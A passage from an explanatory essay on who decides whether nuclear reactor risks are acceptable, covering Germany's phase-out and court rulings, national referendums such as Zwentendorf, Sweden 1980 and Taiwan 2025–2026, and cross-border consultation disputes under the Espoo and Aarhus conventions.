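Parliament approved the Kalkar breeder, but it never ran. Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, records that the builders finished it in 1985. By then, the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power. German states license reactors on the federal government's behalf. According to Quimbee's *The Kalkar II Nuclear Power Plant Case*, the plant had been meeting the licensing requirements until Chernobyl reopened the dispute. The federal minister then instructed the state on how to proceed, and the state challenged the instructions.

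In May 1990 the Constitutional Court ruled that the state had to follow the federal government's instructions. By then the delay had made the project very expensive, and its backers abandoned it in March 1991. The 1978 ruling had made parliament's consent necessary, but that consent was not enough to start the reactor while an elected state government was determined to obstruct it.

### Parliament changes its mind

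Elections changed German policy on the risk of nuclear power more often than new calculations did.

| Year | Decision of the Bundestag | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Each plant may generate a fixed amount of electricity, then must close | A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens governed |
| 2010 | Plants may run about 12 years longer on average | Christian Democrats and Liberals governed |
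| 2011 | No extension, eight plants closed at once, fixed dates for nine others | Fukushima |
| 2022 | The last three plants may run until 15 April 2023 | Energy shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine |

The first phase-out began as an agreement between the government and the electricity companies, which parliament then wrote into law. According to the official reasons for the law, which Energie-Chronik reproduces, German plants were very safe by international standards, but nobody could entirely exclude an accident with a large release, and the country would tolerate that possibility only for a limited time. The reasons cited the 1978 Kalkar ruling, under which citizens had to bear this residual risk, but parliament now proposed to end it.

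After Fukushima, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut down the oldest reactors by executive order, which a court later found unlawful for the Biblis plant. She also appointed an ethics commission under Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, president of the German Research Foundation. Its 17 members included scientists, politicians and clergy. Some people reject nuclear power because they cannot accept the risk of an accident whose damage could be unlimited, while others weigh its risks against those of coal or gas. The commission concluded in May 2011 that both groups could support an exit within ten years, because safer sources of energy were available.

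Germany's Reactor Safety Commission had found no comparable danger from a tsunami or loss of power at German plants. Merkel did not dispute this, but she told MPs on 9 June, in a speech quoted in a Bundestag paper, that the issue was "the reliability of risk assumptions" and of probability analyses. On 30 June the Bundestag approved the phase-out by 513 votes to 79. Kersten (2012) asked whether this was really a farewell to residual risk when the last reactor could run until the end of 2022. Parliament more likely judged the risk tolerable for as long as the country needed to replace the electricity, since it is hard to see why people should have borne an intolerable danger for another 11 years.

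### The price of withdrawing acceptance

Three power companies and the operator of the Krümmel plant complained to the Constitutional Court. They argued that parliament had acted irrationally and contradicted itself by accepting the risk in late 2010 and rejecting it months later without learning anything new about German reactors.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) rejected this argument. The court held that whether to permit a high-risk technology is primarily a political decision, which may depend on whether society accepts the technology. Parliament could therefore aim to end the residual risk quickly even if its only reason was "a political reassessment of the willingness to accept this residual risk". The judges held that Fukushima could legitimately change that willingness even if it revealed no new danger in Germany. They reasoned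 that when an accident is extremely unlikely but could cause extremely extensive damage, judging the risk depends especially on politics and public acceptance.

The Federal Constitutional Court also limited what parliament may do. Public fear alone will often not justify a sudden change that destroys investments the law had encouraged, and a serious interference with rights needs weighty reasons based on realistic risks. Parliament could cancel the 2010 extension without compensation because the extension was only months old and had been a political decision that required nothing in return from the companies. The 2002 electricity allowances were different because companies had received them in return for accepting the first phase-out. Vattenfall would lose about 46,000 gigawatt-hours of its allowance, or about four and a half years of output from one plant, and RWE would lose nearly as much.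 The Court ordered parliament to deal with these losses and with money that companies had invested because of the 2010 extension. After the Court rejected parliament's first remedy, the government agreed in 2021 to pay the companies about €2.4 billion.

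## Referendums on nuclear power

Germany's parliament decided whether society still accepted the risk of reactors, but other countries have asked voters directly. The argument for a referendum is that people can lose their health and their homes in an accident, so nobody else is entitled to decide for them that the electricity is worth the risk. HSE came close to this view when it said that those who bear a risk should have the final say. Unlike a general election, a referendum asks voters about this question alone. The argument works only if voters answer that question and the government then acts on their answer.

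### The national votes

| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Legal effect and aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Allow nuclear power, starting with the Zwentendorf plant | 64% | 50.5% no | Binding; the plant never ran |
| Sweden, 1980 | Three ways of phasing out nuclear power | 76% | 58% for the two slower ways | Advisory; parliament set a 2010 deadline and later dropped it |
| Italy, 1987 | Repeal rules on siting, local payments and foreign projects | 65% | 72–81% yes | Binding; the government also closed its reactors |
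| Switzerland, 1990 | Phase out nuclear power; halt new plants for ten years | 40% | 53% no; 55% yes | Binding; ten-year halt |
| Switzerland, 2003 | Phase out nuclear power; extend the halt | 50% | 66% no; 58% no | Binding; the halt lapsed |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the rules allowing new plants | 55% | 94% yes | Binding; new law in 2026 |
| Lithuania, 2012 | Build a plant at Visaginas | 53% | 65% no | Advisory; the project stalled |
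| Bulgaria, 2013 | Build a new plant | 20% | 61% yes | Turnout too low to bind; parliament refused |
| Switzerland, 2016 | Close reactors after 45 years | 45% | 54% no | Binding; no age limit |
| Switzerland, 2017 | Energy law banning new reactors | 43% | 58% yes | Binding; ban in force |
| Taiwan, 2018 | Repeal the rule that all reactors must stop by 2025 | 55% | 59% yes | Rule repealed; reactors still closed |
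| Taiwan, 2021 | Start the unfinished Lungmen plant | 41% | 53% no | Failed |
| Kazakhstan, 2024 | Build a nuclear plant | 64% | 71% yes | Binding; the government went ahead |
| Taiwan, 2025 | Keep the Maanshan plant running if the regulator finds it safe | 30% | 74% yes | Failed; too few yes votes |
| Taiwan, 2026 | End the "nuclear-free homeland" policy | 63% | 62% yes | Passed on preliminary results; authorises no restart |

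Some referendums on nuclear power are better evidence of public consent than others. In Kazakhstan, police detained opponents of the plant before polling day. In Lithuania in 2008, 91 percent of voters wanted to keep their Soviet-built plant running, but the result was invalid because turnout was 48 percent and the law required half the electorate to take part.

### Austria stops a finished plant

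Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 km west of Vienna, was to be Austria's first nuclear power station. According to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the plant was complete and had every permit it needed when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a referendum. PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for starting the plant was that the country couldn't waste the money already spent on it. The American unions that fought the breeder reactor near Detroit had feared that this kind of argument would always prevail. Austrians nevertheless voted against starting Zwentendorf, by a margin of 30,068 out of nearly 3.2 million votes.

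It is less clear that Austrians were rejecting the risk. Kreisky, a Social Democrat, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no even if they supported nuclear power. *The nuclear power referendum in Austria* (Pelinka, 1983) describes how the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition, with both the trade unions and the employers' associations on the government's side. If about 15,000 voters had switched, the plant would have started, so hostility to Kreisky could easily have decided the result.

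Kreisky stayed in office and won an absolute majority the following May. By then, parliament had banned nuclear power by statute. Some politicians kept trying to reverse the ban until Chernobyl. In 1999, parliament wrote the ban into the constitution.

### Sweden offers three ways to phase out

Sweden had six working reactors and more on the way when it held a referendum on nuclear power in March 1980. All three options would eventually have ended nuclear power in the country. Options 1 and 2 would have let Sweden run up to 12 reactors and then phase them out as its need for electricity allowed. Their wording was almost identical, but Option 2 added public ownership of future large power stations and a tax on excess profits from hydropower, which the Conservatives would not support. Option 3 would have stopped the expansion and closed the six working reactors within ten years.

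Option 2 won 39.1 percent, Option 3 won 38.7 and Option 1 won 18.9, with the rest of the ballots blank. *Energy Opinion Compared Across Time and Space* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2013) attributes the unusual ballot to tactics, since the Social Democrats and the Conservatives both favoured building more reactors but did not want to back a joint proposal. The anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen claims that the Social Democrats added another option for a slow exit to split the vote when opinion was moving towards a quick one.

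Observers disagreed about what the Swedes had decided. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* counted the 58 percent for Options 1 and 2 as a yes to nuclear power. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980) also reported that voters had accepted expansion to as many as 12 reactors. Abrahamson and Johansson (1980), in *Summary of the Swedish Nuclear Power Referendum*, called such reports wrong, arguing that the result meant Sweden would have no working nuclear plants within about 25 years. The ballot supported both readings because it offered expansion first and closure later.

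### Taiwan votes four times in eight years

In 2018 Taiwanese voters repealed the legal deadline for closing the island's reactors. Two months later the economy minister said there would still be no extensions or restarts, citing practical conditions and strong public objection. The last reactor, at Maanshan, closed in May 2025.

That August the opposition Kuomintang and an allied party put its restart to a vote. About 4.3 million people voted yes and 1.5 million voted no. But Taiwanese law also requires yes votes from at least a quarter of all eligible voters, and the proposal fell some 660,000 short. The rule prevents a keen minority from deciding for everyone. It also lets opponents defeat a proposal by staying at home, so the small number of no votes is a poor measure of how many people objected.

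The Kuomintang brought back a broader question on 28 November 2026, this time on the same day as local elections. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) reports that turnout more than doubled from the year before. The yes share fell from 74 to 62 percent, but the proposal passed easily because many more people voted. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026) explains that any restart still needs safety reviews and regulatory approval. The cabinet also wants a solution for nuclear waste and a social consensus, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). Governments could interpret "social consensus" to support almost any decision.

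The restart process was already under way before that vote. Taipower, the state electricity company, submitted a plan to restart Maanshan in March 2026, although a 2025 referendum proposal to restart it had failed. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026)). Officials had also closed the reactors, including Maanshan's, after voters supported them.

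### What the voters were deciding

None of the ballots in the table specified an acceptable level of risk. The 2025 Taiwanese question came closest, allowing Maanshan to run only if the authorities found "no safety concerns", but it left the regulator to decide what counted as a concern. The Swiss proposal of 2016 would have limited the age of reactors rather than the chance of an accident. In a survey after that vote, about three-quarters of Swiss voters said they wanted a country without nuclear plants, so many of those who voted no must have objected to the timetable. None of the Italian questions of 1987 was about whether the country should use nuclear power.

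A ballot measure could specify an acceptable level of risk, such as the goal Frederick Bernthal proposed to the NRC of no more than one severe core damage accident in the country per century. Voters would still have to rely on experts to determine whether a given set of reactors met it.

Accidents affect opinion, but the effect can be brief. In Sweden, Holmberg and Hedberg found that Three Mile Island made attitudes 5 to 10 percentage points more negative, but the shift had vanished by the election that September, six months before the referendum. The accident had a more lasting effect on politicians, because it led the Social Democrats to agree to a referendum. Chernobyl moved Swedish opinion by 10 to 20 points, mostly for less than a year. Italians voted 18 months after Chernobyl and three months after Fukushima, and might have voted differently at another time. It is reasonable to trust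 engineers less after an accident they had called very unlikely, but harder to justify trusting them again a year later if they have fixed nothing.

Party loyalty explains much more of the Swedish result. About 75 percent of voters chose an option that their own party supported. The share was 90 percent among Centre Party and Communist supporters but only 45 percent among Liberals. Some people may have chosen their party because they agreed with it about reactors, but about four in five of those who changed their minds between the 1979 election and the referendum moved towards their party's position. After the vote, many Social Democrats who had opposed nuclear power in 1979 but voted for Option 2 went back to opposing it.

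A voter who can't judge a reactor's risks may sensibly rely on a party that has earned their trust. But if most voters do this, a referendum adds less to a vote in parliament than its supporters hope. Holmberg and Hedberg found, however, that parties' influence on Swedish opinion about nuclear power weakened greatly after 1980, and that members of parliament later followed the voters rather than leading them.

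Energy prices and supply have become more prominent in recent campaigns. The Kuomintang argued in 2026 that Taiwan needed reactors to keep electricity affordable and to supply its chip and AI industries. The political scientist Wei-hao Huang told AsiaOne that he had barely seen the issue in the campaign, and thought the party had used it to turn out its supporters for the local elections. No detailed study of that vote exists yet, so how much prices mattered is unknown.

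### Whether governments kept to the result

After the 1980 vote, the Swedish parliament set 2010 as the deadline for closing every reactor. In 1997 it dropped the deadline but still planned to close the plants gradually. Two reactors at Barsebäck, near Malmö, closed in 1999 and 2005. By then most Swedes opposed these closures, and support for phasing out nuclear power in the long run fell from 57 percent in 1998 to 33 percent in 2005. In June 2010 parliament repealed the phase-out by 174 votes to 172 and allowed new reactors to replace old ones. *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017) describes another turn against nuclear power after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 2014. A later government supported nuclear power again, and in 2023 parliament removed the limit of ten reactors.

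Swedish politicians abandoned the result of the 1980 referendum, but on the whole they were following public opinion. It would be strange to hold people in 2010 to a choice that many of them had been too young to make. The objection is that parliament had asked voters to settle the question and never asked them to reopen it.

On 23 September 2026, Italy's Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power, which voters had rejected in 1987 and 2011 (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The law gives the government 12 months to write the rules for building and running reactors (Pagella Politica, 2026, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*), but does not authorise any. Opponents may try to force another referendum. In Slovenia, the minister responsible for energy says the country doesn't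 need a vote on a second reactor at Krško (Žurnal24, *Ne zanima ga mnenje ljudi o 20-milijardni naložbi*), though most people in a poll reported in Reporter's *Anketa* want one.

Switzerland handles changes of mind better, because voters can challenge any new law. Supporters of nuclear power launched the "Stop the Blackout" initiative to lift the ban on new reactors that voters imposed in 2017. The government responded by proposing a change in the law, which parliament approved in June 2026. Opponents then collected more than 125,000 signatures against it (Swissinfo's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants* (2026)). Only 50,000 are needed to force a vote. The Greens, the Social Democrats and the Liberal Greens are among those who oppose lifting the ban (Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*). On 28 February 2027, the Swiss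 will vote on whether to lift the ban.

### American votes and the limits on what they can decide

The United States has never held a national referendum, but states and local utilities have held many. In June 1976 about two-thirds of California voters rejected Proposition 15. It would have restricted nuclear plants unless their owners accepted full liability for accidents and two-thirds of the state legislature agreed that their safety systems worked and their waste could be stored safely. This was closer to a vote on safety than any of the national referendums in other countries, though it would have left legislators to judge the evidence and set no numerical limit on risk. Six other states rejected similar measures that November.

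Days before the June vote, California's legislature had passed a milder law that barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The utilities sued, arguing that federal law left such decisions to the NRC. In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the California law. The justices reasoned that Congress had made the federal government responsible for radiation safety but left states their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power station and could afford it. California said it feared plants might have to close, at great expense, if there was nowhere to put the waste. The Court accepted this economic reason and declined to look for hidden motives.

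A state may therefore refuse a reactor on economic grounds but not out of fear of an accident. Justices Blackmun and Stevens agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to refuse reactors over safety. The distinction encourages opponents to argue about money even when they are worried about accidents, and legislators who speak openly about safety risk having their laws struck down. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that would have let the legislature close the Vermont Yankee plant, because legislators had acted out of concern for safety.

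A reactor's owner has more freedom to close it than a state does. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public body with an elected board, owned the Rancho Seco plant in California. In June 1989 about 53 percent of its voters chose to close the plant, and it shut down the next day. The NRC had licensed the plant, but a licence does not oblige an owner to run a reactor. The plant had broken down often and customers' bills had risen steeply, so the result is poor evidence that voters found the danger intolerable. Voters in Maine and Oregon kept plants that ran better. Maine's voted three times in the 1980s against closing Maine Yankee, and Oregon's refused three times to shut the Trojan plant.

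### Weighing the case for a vote

Zwentendorf is the best example for supporters of referendums. Officials had given every permission the plant needed, and the people who would have lived with the risk could still refuse it. Neither the American safety goals nor the British limits gave the public that power. Even if many Austrians were voting against Kreisky rather than the reactor, they had a vote on the plant, which the residents of Suffolk never had on Sizewell B.

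However, a majority can approve a reactor without the consent of everyone it puts at risk. In Taiwan's 2025 vote, 43 percent of voters in Pingtung County, where Maanshan stands, said no, the highest share of any county or city, compared with 26 percent across Taiwan. Most voters there still said yes, but the rest of Taiwan could have outvoted them if they had not. Giving the neighbours a veto would fit the argument from consent better, though it would let one county decide where everyone's electricity comes from. The neighbours are also not always the most worried. In Sweden, support for the quick phase-out was lowest in Malmöhus, the county that contained Barsebäck.

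The stronger objection is that a vote for or against nuclear power does not set a level of safety. If voters approve it, someone still has to decide whether a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 is good enough, and so far a regulator or a government has always made that decision. The case for a referendum is therefore stronger on whether to have reactors than on how safe they must be.

Even on that question, a referendum may exclude people who are at risk. Sweden's Barsebäck nuclear plant stood about 20 km from Copenhagen, across a narrow strait, but the Danes who lived there could not vote in Sweden's 1980 referendum.

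## Neighbouring countries and reactors near their borders

Supporters of referendums argue that people must agree to a risk before others impose it on them. If they are right, the Danes living near the Swedish plant at Barsebäck should have been asked too, because wind can carry radioactive material across the border.

Governments that license reactors argue that each state chooses its own energy sources and answers to its own citizens for that choice. A neighbouring country shares the danger of a plant but gets few of the jobs and little of the electricity, so it has little reason to approve it. If neighbours had a veto, Austria, whose constitution bans nuclear power, could also block it in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. But a government accountable only to its own voters has little reason to consider harm to people in other countries.

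International law gave neighbouring countries some recourse before there were power reactors. In 1941 the arbitrators in the *Trail Smelter* case held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington State. But the ruling dealt with damage already done, so it was little help to people worried about a plant that might never have an accident.

### The fallout from Chernobyl

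On 28 April 1986 a worker at Forsmark, a nuclear plant in Sweden, set off a radiation alarm. A reactor at Chernobyl, about 1,100 km away, had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet government had not warned other countries. It announced the accident on the evening of the 28th.

Rain brought the fallout from Chernobyl down in patches across Europe. More than 200,000 square kilometres received enough caesium-137 to count as contaminated, and nearly 30 percent of that area lay outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. British farmers had no way to object to the design of a Soviet reactor, yet Britain restricted the sale of sheep from almost 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions only in 2012.

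Within five months, governments had agreed treaties on warning one another of nuclear accidents and sending help. These treaties apply only after an accident. The main treaty on consulting neighbours before construction followed in 1991. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2019) places it in a line of environmental law that began with the UN's Stockholm Declaration of 1972.

### What the treaties give a neighbour

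Governments signed the treaty in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, and it took effect in 1997. It has more than 40 parties, almost all of them European. The United States signed but never ratified it.

The text, published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, sets out the steps a state must follow when it plans a reactor. The state must notify any country on which the plant is likely to have a significant harmful effect, no later than it informs its own public. If that country wants to take part, it receives an assessment of the plant's environmental effects, including those across the border. People in the affected area may comment on equal terms with the planning state's own public. The two governments then discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the harm. The planning state must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the discussions in its decision, and send the neighbour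 its reasons. It may still approve the plant over the neighbour's objection.

A committee drawn from the member countries examines complaints, and the full membership votes on its findings. The members can declare a breach and recommend a remedy, but they cannot fine anyone or stop construction.

Three other treaties contain related duties.

| Provision | What the licensing state must do | How others can respond |
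|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 17 | Consult nearby members that a proposed plant is likely to affect, and on request give them what they need to assess the danger themselves | Question the state at review meetings |
| Euratom Treaty, Article 37 | Send the European Commission data on planned radioactive discharges, so that it can judge whether they could contaminate another member state | The Commission gives an opinion, which does not bind the state |
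| Aarhus Convention (1998) | Let the public take part in environmental decisions, without discriminating against foreigners | Individuals can complain to a committee, which cannot stop a project |

None of these treaties gives a neighbour a veto or a part in deciding how small the chance of an accident must be. At most, a neighbour can comment on the figure the licensing state has chosen.

Review meetings can examine how a state has applied Article 17 only if the state submits a report, and 13 members submitted none for the 2026 meeting, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety summary (2026). Article 37 has a firmer rule on timing. In a 1988 case about Cattenom, a French plant near Luxembourg and Germany, the European Court of Justice ruled that a government must send its data before it authorises the discharges, when an opinion can still influence the decision.

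### Hinkley Point C and the word "likely"

The duty to notify depends on whether harm abroad is likely, and the licensing state makes that judgement first. The British government concluded that Hinkley Point C was not likely to have significant effects in other countries, so it did not formally consult them before approving the plant in March 2013. The site is 150 miles from the Irish coast, according to Energy Voice.

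An Taisce, Ireland's national trust, challenged the consent in the English courts and lost in the High Court and then, in 2014, in the Court of Appeal. The judges accepted that "likely" could cover a real risk as well as a probable event. But they held that the minister could treat a severe accident as too remote to count and rely on the nuclear regulators to keep the risk that low.

The Espoo committee read the same duty differently, holding that a country must notify its neighbours of a possible accident with grave effects even if the accident is very improbable. In 2016, after a complaint, it found that Britain had failed to meet its obligations. Phoblacht's *Britain’s failure to consult Irish citizens on nuclear plant breached international law* (2016) attributes the complaint to Friends of the Irish Environment. A UN body later said Britain should consider refraining from further work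 at Hinkley Point, according to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*.

The courts' reading is closer to everyday English, but it oddly lets a government avoid hearing its neighbours by calculating that the risk is small. The neighbours may want to be heard precisely because they doubt that calculation. The committee's reading would make consultation almost automatic for every new reactor in Europe. That seems a modest burden, since the neighbours can only comment.

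Neither reading stopped construction. In June 2017 the Espoo parties ended their meeting without endorsing the finding. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) criticised this outcome for leaving other countries no precedent to follow. The same month the Aarhus committee also found against Britain, on a complaint from Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a German Green politician (The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*). In July the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany that it had not breached the Espoo Convention but would welcome comments on the plant. The Espoo parties did not adopt a decision against Britain until February 2019, when the plant was well under construction.

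### Lithuania and the Astravets plant

Belarus suffered more from Chernobyl than any other country. It later built two Russian-designed reactors at Astravets (Ostrovets in Russian), about 20 km from Lithuania and 50 km from its capital, Vilnius. Lithuania took part in the environmental assessment from 2008 and complained to the Espoo committee in June 2011. Lithuania's environment minister said Belarus had not answered its questions about safety standards, according to 15min's *Espoo Committee*.

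| Meeting of the Espoo parties | Decision on Belarus | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | In breach when it began construction | Both reactors under construction |
| June 2017, in Minsk | None | Both reactors under construction |
| February 2019 | In breach over the choice of site | First reactor nearing completion |
| December 2020 | Breach reaffirmed | First reactor on the grid since November |
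| December 2023 | Breach reaffirmed | Both reactors running |

The 2014 decision also urged Belarus to ask the International Atomic Energy Agency for an independent assessment (Mitev, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*, 2014). At their 2019 meeting, the parties found that Belarus had mentioned other possible sites but had not given enough information to justify choosing Astravets (Charter97, *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*). Most decisions at that meeting passed by consensus, but this one and the one on Hinkley Point C were put to a vote and passed by a three-quarters majority (Council of the European Union, 2019).

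Belarus's environment ministry said that the decision had undermined the Convention's credibility and blamed Lithuania's "politicized position" (BelTA's *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019)). Lithuania had planned its own plant at Visaginas, a few kilometres from Belarus, until its voters rejected it, so it was not a neutral judge of sites. The parties ruled only on how Belarus had chosen the site and consulted its neighbours, not on whether the reactors were safe. Complaints on those questions mostly succeeded over 12 years, but they did not move or delay the plant. Lithuania's strongest response was to refuse to buy the electricity, and its supporters presented the 2019 decision as legal backing for the refusal (The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019)).

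### Temelín and Barsebäck

Austria got further with the Czech plant at Temelín, about 50 km from its border, because the Czech Republic was then applying to join the EU and needed the approval of every member, including Austria. Czech engineers started the first reactor in October 2000, and Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. That December the two heads of government met at Melk, in Austria, with the EU's enlargement commissioner. The Czechs agreed to an environmental assessment, a review of the plant's safety and a hotline for reporting incidents. A second agreement in November 2001 listed specific safety improvements.

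In January 2002 about 915,000 Austrians signed a petition to block Czech membership of the EU unless Temelín closed. Their government did not use its veto, and the Czech Republic joined in 2004 with both reactors running. Austria had won better information and some engineering changes, but it lost its main means of pressure when the Czechs joined.

The province of Upper Austria, which owned land with a school on it about 60 km from Temelín, also asked an Austrian court to order the plant's owner, ČEZ, to stop the danger from radiation. Under Austrian law, a neighbour could not obtain such an order against a plant with an Austrian licence and could only claim compensation for damage. The Austrian courts did not extend this protection to plants with foreign licences, but in October 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that they had to, because giving a Czech licence less weight than an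 Austrian one was discrimination by nationality. An Austrian neighbour therefore has to accept the Czech authorities' decision on safety much as a Czech neighbour does, but cannot vote for the Czech government.

Barsebäck is the clearest case of a neighbour getting what it asked for. Danes had protested against the Swedish plant since the 1970s, and their governments pressed Sweden to close it, especially after Chernobyl. Sweden had no legal duty to agree, but in 1997 it chose Barsebäck as the first plant to close under its phase-out, largely because so many people lived nearby in Copenhagen and Malmö. The Swedish government also depended on an agreement with two parties that wanted reactors closed anyway, so Danish pressure may have determined which plant closed first rather than whether any did.

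### Longer lives for old reactors

Most of Europe's reactors predate the Espoo Convention, so neighbouring countries had no right to comment when the reactors were new. Recent disputes have been about whether those countries gain that right when a government lets an old reactor run longer.

In July 2019 the European Court of Justice ruled on the life extension of Doel 1 and 2, reactors near Antwerp and only a few kilometres from the Netherlands. Belgium's parliament had extended their lives by ten years, with upgrades costing about €700 million. The Court treated the extension and upgrades together as a new project, and ruled that Belgium should have assessed its effects at home and in the Netherlands before parliament passed the law. But it allowed national judges to keep such a law in force temporarily if closing the reactors would seriously threaten the electricity supply. Belgium's Constitutional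 Court annulled the law in March 2020 but preserved its effects until the end of 2022, so the reactors kept running.

That December the Espoo parties adopted non-binding guidance on extensions. Within weeks, Italy cited it in a letter to France about a plan to extend the lives of older French reactors (Italy's Practice, *The lifetime extension of French nuclear power plants*, 2022). In June 2023 the French regulator extended the life of one of them, Tricastin 1 in the Rhône valley, without a cross-border assessment. The Espoo committee found France in breach in November 2025, according to Joint Project, a network of campaign groups (*Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance*, 2025).

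The parties were due to vote on the finding in Geneva between 1 and 4 December 2026. A week before, anti-nuclear groups said France intended to block it. According to their statement, in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), the committee considers 13 more French extensions to be in breach. The statement also mentions complaints about plants in Switzerland and Ukraine. France has one vote, but EU countries usually agree a common position at these meetings, and without them a three-quarters majority is impossible. The EU did support the 2019 decision against Britain, which was then still a member.

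France has begun to consult its neighbours. It notified Austria of its safety review of Tricastin 3 and 4 (Environment Agency Austria's *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026)), and by June it had put six old reactors through an environmental assessment. Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026) objects that the documents do not compare the reactors with any other source of energy. If that is right, neighbours can comment on how France runs the plants but have little information with which to argue that France does not need them. Luxembourg has a quieter channel, a joint commission with France on nuclear safety. The commission's 24th meeting, in June, ended with praise for the two countries' cooperation (Chronicle.lu's *Franco-Luxembourg Joint Commission Praises Cooperation on Nuclear Safety* (2026)).

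The committees have come under pressure. According to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, some governments that disliked the Aarhus committee's scrutiny tried to weaken it at the parties' latest meeting in Geneva. In June 2026 the EU was willing to accept the first sentence of a Belarusian addition to an Espoo report, but it asked to reword the second because it feared countries could use Belarus's wording to justify applying the Convention poorly (Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026)).

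### Austria's lawsuits over subsidies

New reactors usually need public money, and the European Commission must approve state aid in the EU. Any member state can challenge an approval in court, which gives Austria a legal way to oppose foreign reactors without showing that they are dangerous.

Austria lost its case over Hinkley Point C in September 2020, when the European Court of Justice held that each member state may choose nuclear power and that the Commission may approve aid for it. Austria won its case over Paks II, two Russian reactors that Hungary planned to finance. On 11 September 2025 the Court annulled the Commission's 2017 approval of the aid because the Commission should have checked whether Hungary could lawfully give the construction contract to a Russian company without competition (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission's decision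 to approve aid*, 2025). Thomas's *When is a Public Procurement Procedure 'Inextricably Linked' to a State Aid* examines the legal argument, which was about whether the contract and the aid could be separated. The judges did not have to consider how likely an accident at Paks was, and the Commission can approve the aid again if it finds that the contract was lawful.

Citizens' groups have less access to the courts than governments do. A 2015 complaint to the Aarhus committee concerned their right to challenge state aid decisions, and the EU was still working out its response ten years later (European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025)).

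### Whose deaths count and who pays

A regulator's choice of risk measure can also leave foreigners out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has an accident once in 100,000 years, and that the accident gives a dose of 10 mSv to each of a million people in a foreign city 60 km away. On HSE's figures, that dose eventually kills 500 of them, and 60 people die on the reactor's own side of the border.

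Each city resident's yearly risk is 1 in 200 million, 400 times below the American cancer objective, which would not cover them anyway because it applies only to people within ten miles. A test of individual risk protects foreigners well enough in one sense, since people further away usually face less danger than those living beside the plant, but it does not account for how many foreigners are exposed. Under a test of societal risk, the result depends on whether the regulator counts deaths across the border. If it does, this accident alone brings the plant up to the British limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people. If it counts only its own citizens, the death toll is 60 and the accident falls outside the test.

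Liability treaties give foreigners and citizens the same rights to compensation, but neither group can count on being compensated in full. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers much of western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to any country. Both make the operator liable without proof of fault and normally send all claims to the courts of the country where the accident happened. In return, they let governments cap what the operator pays. Since 2022, the Paris Convention has required any cap to be at least €700 million, and for countries that have also joined a supplementary treaty, public funds raise the total to €1.5 billion. Some countries, including Germany, set no cap. TEPCO has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the Fukushima accident, dozens of times the €1.5 billion available under the two treaties.

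The Soviet Union belonged to neither treaty in 1986 and paid nothing to foreign victims of Chernobyl. Austria has stayed out of both, and its 1999 law lets victims sue in Austria for unlimited damages. They might still struggle to collect, because a foreign operator keeps most of its assets at home, where the courts may apply the cap. The victims or their own government would then have to bear the rest of the loss.

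## Whether comparison with everyday dangers justifies an imposed risk

Regulators have mostly told people near a reactor that they should accept its risk because it is small compared with the dangers they already face. The NRC's safety goals cap a plant's risk at 0.1 percent of existing risks, and HSE noted that its limit for the public matched the risk of dying on the roads.

Comparing a risk with everyday dangers helps people judge its size, since a figure like 1 in 2 million means little to most of them. It is less clear that the comparison gives anyone the right to impose the risk. A thousand separately licensed activities could each add 0.1 percent to people's risk of death and together double it. Everyday risks also change over time. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year in the 1980s, but by 2022 the figure was nearly 7 in 10,000, mainly because of drug overdoses.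 Read literally, the NRC's objective would have allowed reactors to become about a third more dangerous as a result. The method for advanced reactors that the NRC's staff endorsed in 2020 is still based on the 1980s figure.

### Starr's inference from past behaviour

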